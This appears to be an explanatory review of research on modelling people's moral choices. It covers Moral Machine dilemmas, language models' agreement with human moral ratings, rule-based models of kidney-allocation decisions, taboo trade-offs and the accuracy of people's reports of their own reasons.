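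The largest gap between the hybrid model and the data came from a dilemma in which a car could either stay on course and kill a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, or swerve and hit a dog and three cats. In the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents stayed on course, while the hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues then found 44 similar dilemmas, with the same types of people facing an equal number of cats and dogs and no crossing signal. In those, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people, so the largest gap did not reflect a real pattern in moral choice.

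Agrawal and colleagues call this result noise, but chance alone can't explain it. If 20% of people would really kill the humans, the share among 649 independent respondents would typically be within two percentage points of that. Similar cases include a dilemma in which almost none of 1,124 respondents killed the group on the left, although the network predicted that 44% would. Automated responses or a recording fault seem more likely than hundreds of people sharing the same odd view, though Agrawal and colleagues don't establish the cause.

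The formula doesn't explain why the network helped here, because it assumes errors that average zero, and these did not. The network helped because it learned from so many neighbouring dilemmas that one corrupted dilemma could hardly affect it. If a fault had affected every dilemma with cats, the network would have learned the fault.

The same smoothing could also hide a real exception. In the dilemma with the second-largest gap, only 5.1% of 924 respondents chose to kill an old woman and a pregnant woman, who were crossing illegally, to spare a dog and a cat. The network predicted 25.8%. In 12 of 13 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 14.7% and 35.8%, so Agrawal and colleagues again trusted the network's prediction. They are probably right, but respondents may have felt unusual sympathy for this particular pair of women.

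### What the network revealed

The gaps between the hybrid model and the network were more informative. In one example from the earlier version of the study, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and could swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. About 78% of respondents saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the choice model predicted only 41%. The choice model subtracted points for her illegal crossing and for the swerve needed to save her, and together these penalties outweighed her advantage over a cat. Respondents evidently cared much less about signals and swerving when choosing between a human and an animal.

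Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a feature for any choice between humans and animals. A second cluster of errors led them to add one for old against young. Both contrasts were among the six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the website, so the researchers added the other four. The network was not given these contrasts, which is good evidence that the method can find real structure. That structure may partly come from the website's design, though, since visitors saw each contrast at least twice in a session. Later rounds added features such as doctors against other people, and combinations of the contrasts with signals and swerving.

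| Model | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Swerving and signals only | 63.0% |
| Character types only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of the two | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations (final model) | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Table lookup (not tested on held-out dilemmas) | 80.4% |

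The whole process raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, or 12 more correct predictions per thousand answers. For most purposes the simple model was already good enough. The small gain still matters because the errors were concentrated in some kinds of dilemma, where the hybrid model predicted the opposite of what most people chose. An AI system that relied on it would have been wrong about public opinion in all of those dilemmas.

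Agrawal and colleagues also tried an automatic search, which started with pairs and triples of the hybrid model's features and discarded those that didn't help. It ended with 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%, lower than the hybrid model's accuracy with the six contrasts. A contrast such as humans against animals depends on which of the twenty character types are present or absent on each side, so it can't be expressed as a pair or triple of features.

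They describe their final model as entirely interpretable, but its roughly 200 weights need careful reading. The model captures the preference for humans over animals in a separate feature for choices between the two, which has a weight of 1.034. The individual weights for a man and a dog are therefore almost equal, at 0.339 and 0.333. A policymaker who looked only at these individual weights would wrongly conclude that respondents valued a dog almost as much as a man.

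The table-lookup figure shows how much room for improvement was left. For each dilemma, Agrawal and colleagues counted how many respondents gave the majority answer. A model that sees only the dilemma has to make the same prediction for everyone who faces it, so it can't match more of those answers than the lookup does. But they scored the lookup on the same answers they built it from, which makes the bound too high. A dilemma with a single respondent counts as perfectly predictable. If three respondents flipped coins, the majority answer would still match 75% of their answers on average.

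The highest accuracy such a model can reach is therefore probably between 76.8% and 80.4%, and the network may be close to it. The remaining errors come from disagreement between people and from people who would answer differently another day. A model given information about the respondent could exceed this limit.

### Three effects tested on new participants

Some patterns found by searching a huge dataset will be accidental, so Agrawal and colleagues ran new experiments to test three of the patterns they had found. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people online.

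In the first experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a person. Between 63% and 78% saved the person if he was a criminal, depending on the signal and the car's direction, compared with 79% to 91% for a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people exclude criminals from the protection they give other humans. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because a model that gave criminals a low weight would make the same prediction. Their own model provides stronger evidence, since it already gave criminals a low weight and still needed an extra feature for dilemmas between criminals and animals. The new participants also saved the criminal more often than Moral Machine visitors, only 37% to 56% of whom did so in the same dilemmas.

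The second experiment concerned children who cross illegally. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. A weighted sum gives the same prediction for both choices, because the added adults cancel out. Moral Machine visitors treated the two choices alike when the child's side was crossing legally. When it was crossing illegally, they saved the child alone 11 to 13 percentage points more often than the child with an adult. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people blame adults, but not children, for breaking the law.

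The evidence from the new participants is weaker. The gaps shrank to between 5 and 8 points, and three of the four were significant. One of the eight comparisons that should have shown no difference showed a gap of 6 points. The two columns in the results table are also reversed relative to the text and the Moral Machine figures, which looks like a labelling mistake.

In the third experiment, some crossings had no signal, so participants couldn't tell whether the person was crossing legally. Agrawal and colleagues asked whether the share who saved the person in front of the car would fall halfway between the shares for legal and illegal crossing. It roughly did for women and athletes. For example, 55% saved a woman, compared with a halfway point of 50%. The share fell well short for men and large people, with 14% saving a man, compared with a halfway point of 25%. All eight comparisons came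 out as predicted. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that participants gave the benefit of the doubt only to the person they already wanted to save.

A simpler explanation is that the logistic curve bends. Suppose a man's score is −1.8 when there is no signal, which gives him a 14% chance of being saved. A signal raises his score by 1.7 if he is crossing legally and lowers it by 1.7 if he isn't. His chances become 48% and 3%, which average to the observed 25%. A woman with a score of 0.2 has a 55% chance without a signal and an average chance of 53% with one. So the ordinary additive model can produce the asymmetry while applying the same rule to men and women. The gap in the original data was wider, at 19% against 39%, and explaining it would require a considerably stronger signal effect.

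### Language models and average judgements

A network trained on the Moral Machine can predict only Moral Machine dilemmas. A large language model accepts any dilemma that someone can put into words, so it could in principle predict people's answers to questions that nobody has asked them yet. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. (Other researchers trained a model called Delphi on crowdsourced moral judgements directly.)

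In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the scenarios were too familiar. They took 30 and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four language models, including Centaur, a model trained to predict people's answers in psychology experiments.

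| | Correlation with people's average ratings, original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to free "wrongfully convicted" prisoners became one to free "rightfully convicted" prisoners, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, but GPT-4o-mini still rated the campaign 3.81.

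The high correlations for the original scenarios are less impressive than they look, because people rated every scenario either clearly good (2.4 or above) or clearly bad (−1.96 or below). Scoring every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would give a correlation of 0.99 with people's average ratings. The reworded scenarios are a harder test because many of their ratings lie in between. But some of them are absurd, such as rescuing "a tree from an injured kitten", and it's not clear that predicting judgements of those is useful. All four models are also old, and current ones may well no longer miss a change such as "shame" to "shave".

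*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that language models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but were more uncompromising than people were. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) showed that such answers can change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand.

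Several later studies have examined how models' judgements shift when the situation changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Cheung and colleagues that language models amplify cognitive biases. Such amplification is a difference between a model's tendency and a group's, so it doesn't measure how well the model would predict any one member of the group.

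Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then varied the context, for instance by making the hostages the reader's family. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas and pooled the answers into one imaginary respondent, so they too measured agreement with an average. People's willingness to break the rule rose by 12 percentage points when it would help someone close to them, and by 8 points when the description spelled out the benefits. For most models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

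Models that agreed with people on the basic dilemmas did not always match how people's judgements shifted when the description changed. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the pooled respondent on 65% of the basic dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50%. An older, much smaller model agreed on only 35%, but when the description made the benefits or the suffering more vivid, its judgements shifted more like people's than those of the other two models did. These rankings are rough because they are based on only 20 dilemmas.

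A model's answer also depends on whether it is asked for a judgement or a prediction. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presented six models with the same crimes and asked whether it is right to report the culprit, whether people do report the culprit, and whether the model would. The models nearly always judged reporting to be right, but predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. Their answers about what they would do themselves followed their judgements of what is right. Anyone who uses those answers to forecast human behaviour is therefore likely to overestimate how often people report their friends.

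Averages also hide disagreement. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better, given two acts by each. Adding up the ratings of the separate acts explained 73% of the variation in the models' ratings of people. But all ten models gave extra credit for extreme virtue, ranking someone with one heroic act and one minor wrong above someone with two minor good deeds, even when the totals were nearly equal. On five such comparisons, 25 human participants were divided, while all ten models favoured the same person. A model could predict the majority's choice perfectly here without showing that a minority disagreed, and running ten models instead of one would not help.

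These are the newest models in any of the comparisons, and their developers have since released stronger ones. How well current models predict people's moral judgements is an open question.

### Centaur and the prediction of individuals

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model that predicts individuals' choices. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. It reads the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next response. For participants it had not seen in training, it typically gave the response they actually chose a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for specialised cognitive models.

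The participant's earlier answers contribute a lot to Centaur's accuracy. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, examined two experiments on non-moral choices where the researchers could estimate a noise ceiling, the best possible score for a model that knows only the question. The model beat the ceiling when it could see the person's previous answers, but reached only about half of the ceiling when it had to predict each answer separately.

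Moral choice is a small part of the evidence. Centaur's training data contained no Moral Machine answers, and Binz and colleagues used the Moral Machine as one of six extra tests on unfamiliar tasks. They report that Centaur captured people's behaviour in all six. Zilberstein and colleagues' heart transplant study tested predictions of individuals' moral choices more directly, and the language models did no better than a weighted sum.

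Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition, rather than the accuracy of its predictions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models only behaviour, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concludes that it relies on producing human-looking outputs and departs from the constraints in theories of human learning.

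*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) also raises doubts about the predictions. It tested Centaur on four experiments with the task instructions removed, or replaced with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did worse than with the real instructions but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. The paper infers that Centaur exploits statistical patterns in people's responses, such as a habit of repeating the last answer. The false instruction is a questionable test, because the transcript showed participants ignoring it, and a good forecaster would have ignored it too. The result with no instructions is more worrying for anyone who wants predictions about a new dilemma, where there are no earlier answers to learn from.

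Binz and colleagues also used Centaur for scientific regret minimization, in place of a network trained on the task. This let them study an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, who chose between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that participants counted the positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. This rule fitted better than the original researchers' models but worse than Centaur. The rule mispredicted choices where participants followed a better expert against the majority. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced it with a blend of counting and trusting the best experts, which fitted as well as Centaur.

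Binz and colleagues' formula for blending shortcuts is itself a weighted sum, although they conclude that people combine shortcuts instead of using one. Counting gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and trusting the best experts gives them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal blend gives 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and the model adds up the ratings with those weights. The model they improved on was also a weighted sum, with weights fixed in advance at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their procedure found weights that fit people's choices better, but it did not establish whether those people were counting, following an expert or adding up weighted ratings.

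## Modelling the rules people use

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Ten interpreted patients' features in ways that a weighted sum can't express, for example by considering whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

The interviewers deliberately made the choices hard. The first comparison used two features that the participant had called relevant, with one favouring each patient. The other two comparisons came from an earlier survey in which people had often changed their answers, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other. Participants' rules were clearest in hard cases. When every feature they cared about favoured the same patient, they seemed to decide quickly, and almost any rule would have given the same answer.

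### The rules people described

Three participants treated dependents as "any or none". One of them explained that whether one child or two might lose a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". For four participants, waiting time mattered only once it reached five to ten years. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so this threshold probably came from the briefing.

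Most participants also ignored working hours altogether. Others ignored a feature only when the two patients were close on it. One participant, for example, dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time and based the decision on life-years instead.

Some participants counted points. One gave patient A three points, for dependents, life-years and normal weight, and patient B two, for working hours and waiting time. The participant added that dependents and life-years mattered more, so the rule mixed counting with weighting. When another comparison tied, the same participant chose by the most important feature.

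Several participants relied on a single feature, either from the start or after cancelling out the others. One put life-years first and looked at dependents only if the life-years were close. Two participants chose different patients in the same comparison because one went only by life-years and the other only by waiting time.

How much a feature mattered could also depend on the rest of the case. Two participants said that dependents matter only if the children are young, or if the patient is young enough that the children probably are. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

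The interviews don't show that people never weigh features. Of the five strategies that Keswani and colleagues asked about, many participants chose assigning weights and adding them up as the best match for their own, although they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. (Some may have been recommending a policy instead of describing themselves.)

A few participants may not have had a settled rule. One said that working hours shouldn't matter, then started treating them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Two others changed their minds about dependents when the interviewers asked for their reasons.

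### Four rules and one pair of patients

The two patients used earlier to illustrate the weighted sum show how much the rule can matter. Patient A has two dependents, would gain 10 life-years and had three drinks a day. Patient B has no dependents, would gain 20 life-years and didn't drink.

| Rule | What it finds | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.6 per dependent, 0.1 per life-year, −0.2 per drink) | 1.6 points for A, 2.0 for B | B, about 60% of the time |
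| Count the features | A leads on dependents; B leads on life-years and drinking | B |
| Any dependents first | Only A has dependents | A |
| Life-years first | 10 for A, 20 for B | B |

Three of the four rules lead to B, so a researcher who sees someone choose B can conclude only that this person probably doesn't put dependents first.

Which features someone ignores can matter as much as how they combine the rest. Some interviewees thought a patient's past drinking should be ignored. Without it, the count is tied at one each, and the weighted sum favours A by 2.2 to 2.0.

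### The two-stage model

Cousins and colleagues designed a model that could learn such rules from a person's choices. In its first stage, an editing rule turns each feature into points. An "any or none" editing rule gives a patient with no dependents zero points and gives every other patient the same positive number. If someone ignores past crimes, their editing rule gives zero points for any number of them. In the second stage, a combining rule compares the edited features and picks a patient.

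They support this design with five axioms, which are basic conditions on how people choose. In the axioms, H(x, y) is the probability that a person chooses patient x over patient y.

1. Complementarity: the order of presentation makes no difference, so H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x).
2. Weak transitivity: the comparisons of x with y and of y with z contain all the information needed to compare x with z. In symbols, H(x, z) = f(H(x, y), H(y, z)) for some continuous function f.
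3. Codomain span: for every patient x and every probability p between 0 and 1, there is some patient y with H(x, y) = p.
4. Noninteractive compositionality: take patient x and change one feature to get y′, a different feature to get y″, or both to get y‴. Then H(x, y‴) can be worked out from H(x, y′) and H(x, y″).
5. Conditionally interactive compositionality: the same holds for any two features outside a chosen set of "condition" features, which may alter how the other features count.

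The first three axioms imply that every patient has a score. Cousins and colleagues prove that f must amount to addition on a stretched scale, so that for some S-shaped function σ,

H(x, z) = σ(σ⁻¹(H(x, y)) + σ⁻¹(H(y, z)))

If σ is the logistic function, σ⁻¹ turns a probability into log-odds. Suppose someone chooses x over y 73% of the time, and y over z 73% of the time. Each probability has log-odds of about 1, and the sum is about 2, so the person should choose x over z about 88% of the time.

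To get the scores, pick any patient r as a reference point and let h(x) = σ⁻¹(H(x, r)). By complementarity, swapping two patients only changes the sign of σ⁻¹, so the equation becomes

H(x, y) = σ(h(x) − h(y))

Adding the fourth axiom splits the score into one part for each feature:

h(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

These parts are the editing rules. If each one is a straight line, the model is the ordinary weighted sum. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth lets an editing rule change with a condition feature. For instance, life-years could count for more when a patient has no dependents.

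The model is more flexible than a weighted sum because each feature can have its own curve, but it still adds up points. This excludes one of the rules that interviewees described. Cousins and colleagues mention counting as a possible combining rule, but counting features violates weak transitivity, as these three patients show:

| | Dependents | Life-years gained | Drinks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
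| Patient C | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Patient D | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Patient E | 0 | 20 | 2 |

Someone who counts features picks C over D, D over E, and E over C, each time by two features to one. No scores can produce this circle, because C's score would have to be higher than D's, D's higher than E's, and E's higher than C's. The rule "any dependents first" is easier to model with scores. The axioms don't allow complete certainty, but giving a very large number of points for having dependents approximates the rule closely enough.

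### Accuracy on real and simulated choices

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on two sets of kidney comparisons that their group had already collected. Participants had answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days. The researchers removed repeated questions and sessions with failed attention checks, which left about 383 answers from each of 15 people, who saw four features, and about 330 from each of 40 people, who saw five. They fitted each model to 70% of a person's answers, predicted the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

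They also simulated five decision-makers, each making 1,000 choices using rules from the interviews. One first looks for any dependents, then compares life-years, then waiting time. Another only counts features.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model (weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
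| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On real people's choices, the two-stage model ties with the weighted sum in one study and leads by one percentage point in the other, with standard deviations of five or six points, so these results give no reason to prefer it for prediction. Its lead is clearer on the simulated choices, where the researchers had built in thresholds and priorities. However, it does no better than a logistic model or a neural network for the simulated decision-maker who only counts, as expected from the circle of patients C, D and E.

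Real people may use thresholds less consistently than simulated people do, or they may use them consistently in surveys that barely reveal it. In the study of 15 people, for example, patients had zero, one or two dependents, and a straight line approximates a threshold fairly well over such a short range.

One of the simulations gives better evidence of process accuracy. Its decision-maker gives a point for more life-years, a point for any dependents and a point for more than six years of waiting, with some random noise. The fitted editing rules correctly jumped at one dependent and after six years, while the logistic model and the decision tree didn't make these jumps easy to see. So the method can recover thresholds when someone uses them and the rest of the process fits the model.

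The method's results for real people are harder to interpret. For one of the study's 15 participants, dependents and drinking mattered most and crimes hardly at all. Life-years counted only when a patient had no dependents, and the first dependent counted far more than the second. This description is much richer than a list of weights. It predicted 78% of the participant's held-out choices, compared with 76% for the weighted sum, but the accuracy varied by four or five points between random splits. With only three possible numbers of dependents, it is also hard to distinguish a threshold from a concern that tapers off as dependents are added.

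Cousins and colleagues did not ask participants whether the fitted rules matched their thinking, and they say the model still needs user studies. They also say their axioms describe an ideal process, which people are known to depart from. A good match with the axioms might therefore reflect how someone would like to decide rather than how they do.

### Telling rules apart

Most randomly drawn comparisons do little to distinguish between rules, but a researcher can choose comparisons that distinguish between them. The table adds two such comparisons to the pair worked through above.

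| | Patient A | Patient B | Weighted sum | Counting | Any dependents first | Life-years first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison 1 | 1 dependent, 21 life-years, 6 drinks | 0 dependents, 20 life-years, 0 drinks | B | A | A | A |
| Comparison 2 | 1 dependent, 10 life-years, 0 drinks | 0 dependents, 21 life-years, 3 drinks | A | A | A | B |
| Earlier pair | 2 dependents, 10 life-years, 3 drinks | 0 dependents, 20 life-years, 0 drinks | B | B | A | B |

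Each rule produces a different pattern of choices. The pattern for counting (A, A, B) is especially useful because no weighted sum can produce it. The differences between the patients in the earlier pair are the sum of the differences in Comparisons 1 and 2, so a weighted sum that favours A in both comparisons must also favour A in the earlier pair.

Real people make mistakes, so a researcher would need to repeat each comparison. With the weights in the example, the scores in Comparison 2 are 1.6 and 1.5, so the choice is almost random. A two-stage model with "any or none" readings could also produce A, A, B. To rule out that explanation, the researcher would need to find someone whose choices reliably form a cycle, as a pure counter's do with patients C, D and E.

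Keswani and colleagues suggest another kind of question, asking people to fill in a missing value that would make the two patients equal. In the earlier pair, the researcher could leave out patient B's life-years. The person with the weighted sum would answer 16. Someone who counts features would answer 10, because each patient is ahead on one of the other features. Someone who puts a patient with any dependents first couldn't give a number.

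Response times could also help. Someone who checks for dependents and then stops should decide the earlier pair quickly, while someone who weighs everything should be slow, because the scores are close. Cousins and colleagues included a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold and learns from response times. It predicted 89% and 88% of choices in the two studies, no more than the weighted sum did without response times. But that comparison tested how well the models predicted choices, not whether the response times followed the pattern that a particular rule implies.

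*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) lists slower responses, greater disruption under time pressure or mental load, and more complex explanations as signs of deeper moral reasoning. These signs indicate how much someone is thinking, which isn't enough to identify the rule they are using. The paper also argues that moral theories are best understood as strategies for reasoning with limited time and computing power. If this is right, the same person might count features in a survey but weigh them carefully on a committee, and a model fitted to the survey would describe only the quick method.

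The reasons people give are the most direct evidence of the rules they use, and the interviews would be hard to replace. But participants may leave out considerations that influenced them, and may misreport their rules. The claim that a model reproduces how people decide would be much stronger if someone's stated reasons, response times and answers to specially chosen comparisons all supported the same rule.

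### Whether prediction is enough

For many purposes, it isn't necessary to know the rule people use. If two models choose the same patient in every case a hospital will face, the same people get kidneys whichever model the hospital uses. Accuracy is also easier to check than a decision process. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for online recommendations.

The most persuasive reply is that models that score surveyed cases similarly can disagree sharply on new ones. Suppose one model gives a patient 0.6 points per dependent, and another gives 0.9 points for having any dependents at all. For patients with up to two dependents, the models' scores never differ by more than 0.3, so a survey that stops at two could hardly tell the models apart. Now suppose that a patient with six children, who would gain 10 life-years, is competing with a childless patient who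 would gain 20, and neither drinks. At 0.1 points per life-year, the first model gives the parent a 93% chance of being chosen, and the second gives 48%.

This is a good reason to care about the process, though modelling it helps only if the model is right. The two-stage model learns a separate value for each number of dependents in the survey, so it has no value for six. Someone has to decide how to extend the values to six, and "any or none" is only one option.

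The other reply is about trust. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. Cousins and colleagues argue that kidney allocation has no ground truth to check a model against, so users can validate the model only by examining how it decides.

That argument supports models that people can read, but not necessarily models that reproduce how people reason. A hospital could publish a simple points system that matches nobody's reasoning, and patients could still inspect and object to it. Whether people trust a model more when it follows their own rules is an open empirical question. In the interviews, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with considerable human oversight.

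### Taboo trade-offs and rules with exceptions

People may also dislike the very idea of exchanging one feature for another. Psychologists call a trade-off taboo when it gives up something sacred, such as human life, for something secular, such as money. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, were the first to build this into a choice model. They added a penalty to the weighted sum:

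V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + τI

V is the option's score, the x's are its features and the β's are their weights. I equals 1 if the option is worse than the alternative on a sacred feature and better on a secular one, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ should be negative. It applies in one direction only, because spending money to save lives is not taboo.

Chorus and colleagues asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 road investment plans that would change car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. The estimated penalty for taboo trade-offs was almost as large as the effect of 20 extra minutes of travel a day, but the estimate was imprecise. Including the penalty barely improved the model, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual support for a plan from 3.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Participants did not find taboo trade-offs significantly harder than other trade-offs,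 which is a little surprising if the penalty reflects moral discomfort.

In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) found a much clearer penalty among 708 Dutch respondents who chose between health insurance policies with different premiums and numbers of patient deaths. People would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives in the ordinary model but only €0.57 in the model with a penalty, because the ordinary model's weight on deaths included the penalty.

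People would also pay €20.26 a month to avoid a taboo trade-off in which more patients die and premiums fall below today's level. With this penalty, preventing 5,000 deaths in such a case is worth about €23 a month, compared with about €10 without it, so it would be wrong to conclude that people value lives less than the ordinary model suggests.

A simpler rule, leaning towards the policy with fewer deaths whatever the numbers, could explain much of this result. People chose between fewer deaths and a lower premium, so anyone following this rule would also seem to apply a flat penalty. But this rule wouldn't easily explain why the penalty was about twice as large when premiums fell below today's level as when they rose under both policies.

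In a second survey, Smeele and colleagues asked 691 people about organ transplant policy and found no penalty on average. When they divided the respondents into four groups, only one, with about 16% of respondents, had a penalty, and the evidence for it was weak. They had also decided to set the penalty to zero in any group where it came out significantly positive, so the grouped results could not show anyone behaving contrary to the theory. They did not test whether the penalty improves predictions of new choices.

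Neither a fixed penalty nor a large weight can represent someone who refuses to exchange lives for money at any price. Representing that refusal takes a different kind of model, such as a strict priority rule.

Other moral rules apply by default but can be broken in some circumstances. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. They used 25 scenarios set at a deli, an airport security check and a bathroom, and analysed answers from 301 participants. They suggest that a deli customer who has dropped a spoon can probably go straight to the front for a new one. A customer who wants tap water usually can too, but one who wants a soda can't, even if both would delay the line equally. The length of the delay therefore can't be the only thing that matters.

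Awad and colleagues propose that people quickly and habitually follow the rule against cutting in line, and use slower reasoning to find exceptions. That reasoning may be about outcomes, or about whether everyone could agree to let people act this way. To capture both kinds of reasoning, they asked participants to estimate the delay, the benefit to the person cutting in, the harm to those waiting, and what would happen if people could always cut in for that reason.

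A network of conditional preferences represents the judgements, using statements such as "prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat". These statements rank options without fixing how much of one feature makes up for another, so a rule can apply in one setting and not in another without being given a weight. The participants' estimates offer some evidence of how they reached their judgements. But the same people gave both the estimates and the judgements, and someone who has already decided that a customer may cut in could well estimate a shorter delay.

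## Whether stated priorities match the choices people make

The kidney interviews and the study of cutting in line both used people's own accounts as evidence of how they decide. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how reliable that evidence is. If people can observe what drives their choices, researchers could ask for their priorities directly instead of collecting hundreds of comparisons. But people's answers could be wrong if they are only guessing at their own reasons.

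### The case that people guess

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case that people guess at the reasons for their choices. In one demonstration, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked.

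They also cite a moral example from the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more witnesses are present. Participants insisted that the other witnesses had not affected them, no matter how the researchers asked. People who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that witnesses would make no difference.

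Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked what caused a response, they judge which causes are plausible rather than remembering how they reached it. They mostly rely on theories they share with the people around them. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may just have worked out why people generally enjoy parties. On this account, people will often be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one, but they will be no more accurate than an outsider.

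Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Participants read a job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Outsiders who had not read the application guessed how such facts would influence people. For ratings of intelligence, participants' average reports correlated at 0.94 with the facts' real effects, and the outsiders' guesses were equally accurate (0.98). For the other three qualities, the correlations for participants' reports were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate.

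However, this experiment provides little evidence about individuals. Each participant read only one version of the application, so the researchers could measure the average effect of the spilled coffee but not its effect on any particular reader. Averaging the reports also removed anything people knew about themselves that wasn't true of others. And each correlation compared only five facts.

Experiments on "choice blindness" give another reason to doubt people's stated priorities. The experimenter gives people false feedback about what they chose, and some don't notice and explain a choice they never made. In a thesis on the subject, Vogel takes this as a sign that self-knowledge depends heavily on interpretation. The experiments show that people can invent reasons without realising it, but they don't measure how often this happens when nobody is deceiving them.

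Nisbett and Wilson's theory gives only limited reason to distrust moral surveys, because it predicts accurate reports when the real influences on a choice are easy to notice and plausible. A kidney comparison lists its features on the screen, and nearly all of them are plausible reasons for a choice. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could partly report the weights they gave to different indicators, which they attribute to professional training. People would miss influences such as the order of the features or a patient's position on the screen, but surveys seldom ask about those.

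### Choices between homes and between films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested each person's self-knowledge individually. Their five studies included 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 were outside observers. Each chooser compared 100 pairs of options described by nine attributes. In two studies, the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size and kitchen quality. In another, the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, the choosers reported how much each attribute had counted and which method they had used to decide.

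The questions about method covered three shortcuts: relying on a single attribute, giving the same weight to every attribute that counts at all, and noting which option is ahead on an attribute but not by how much. These combine into six methods, including a full weighted sum with no shortcuts. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's choices, and the full weighted sum fit best for only 40% of people. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, so they may have mistaken some accurate reports for errors.

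| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported the best-fitting method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

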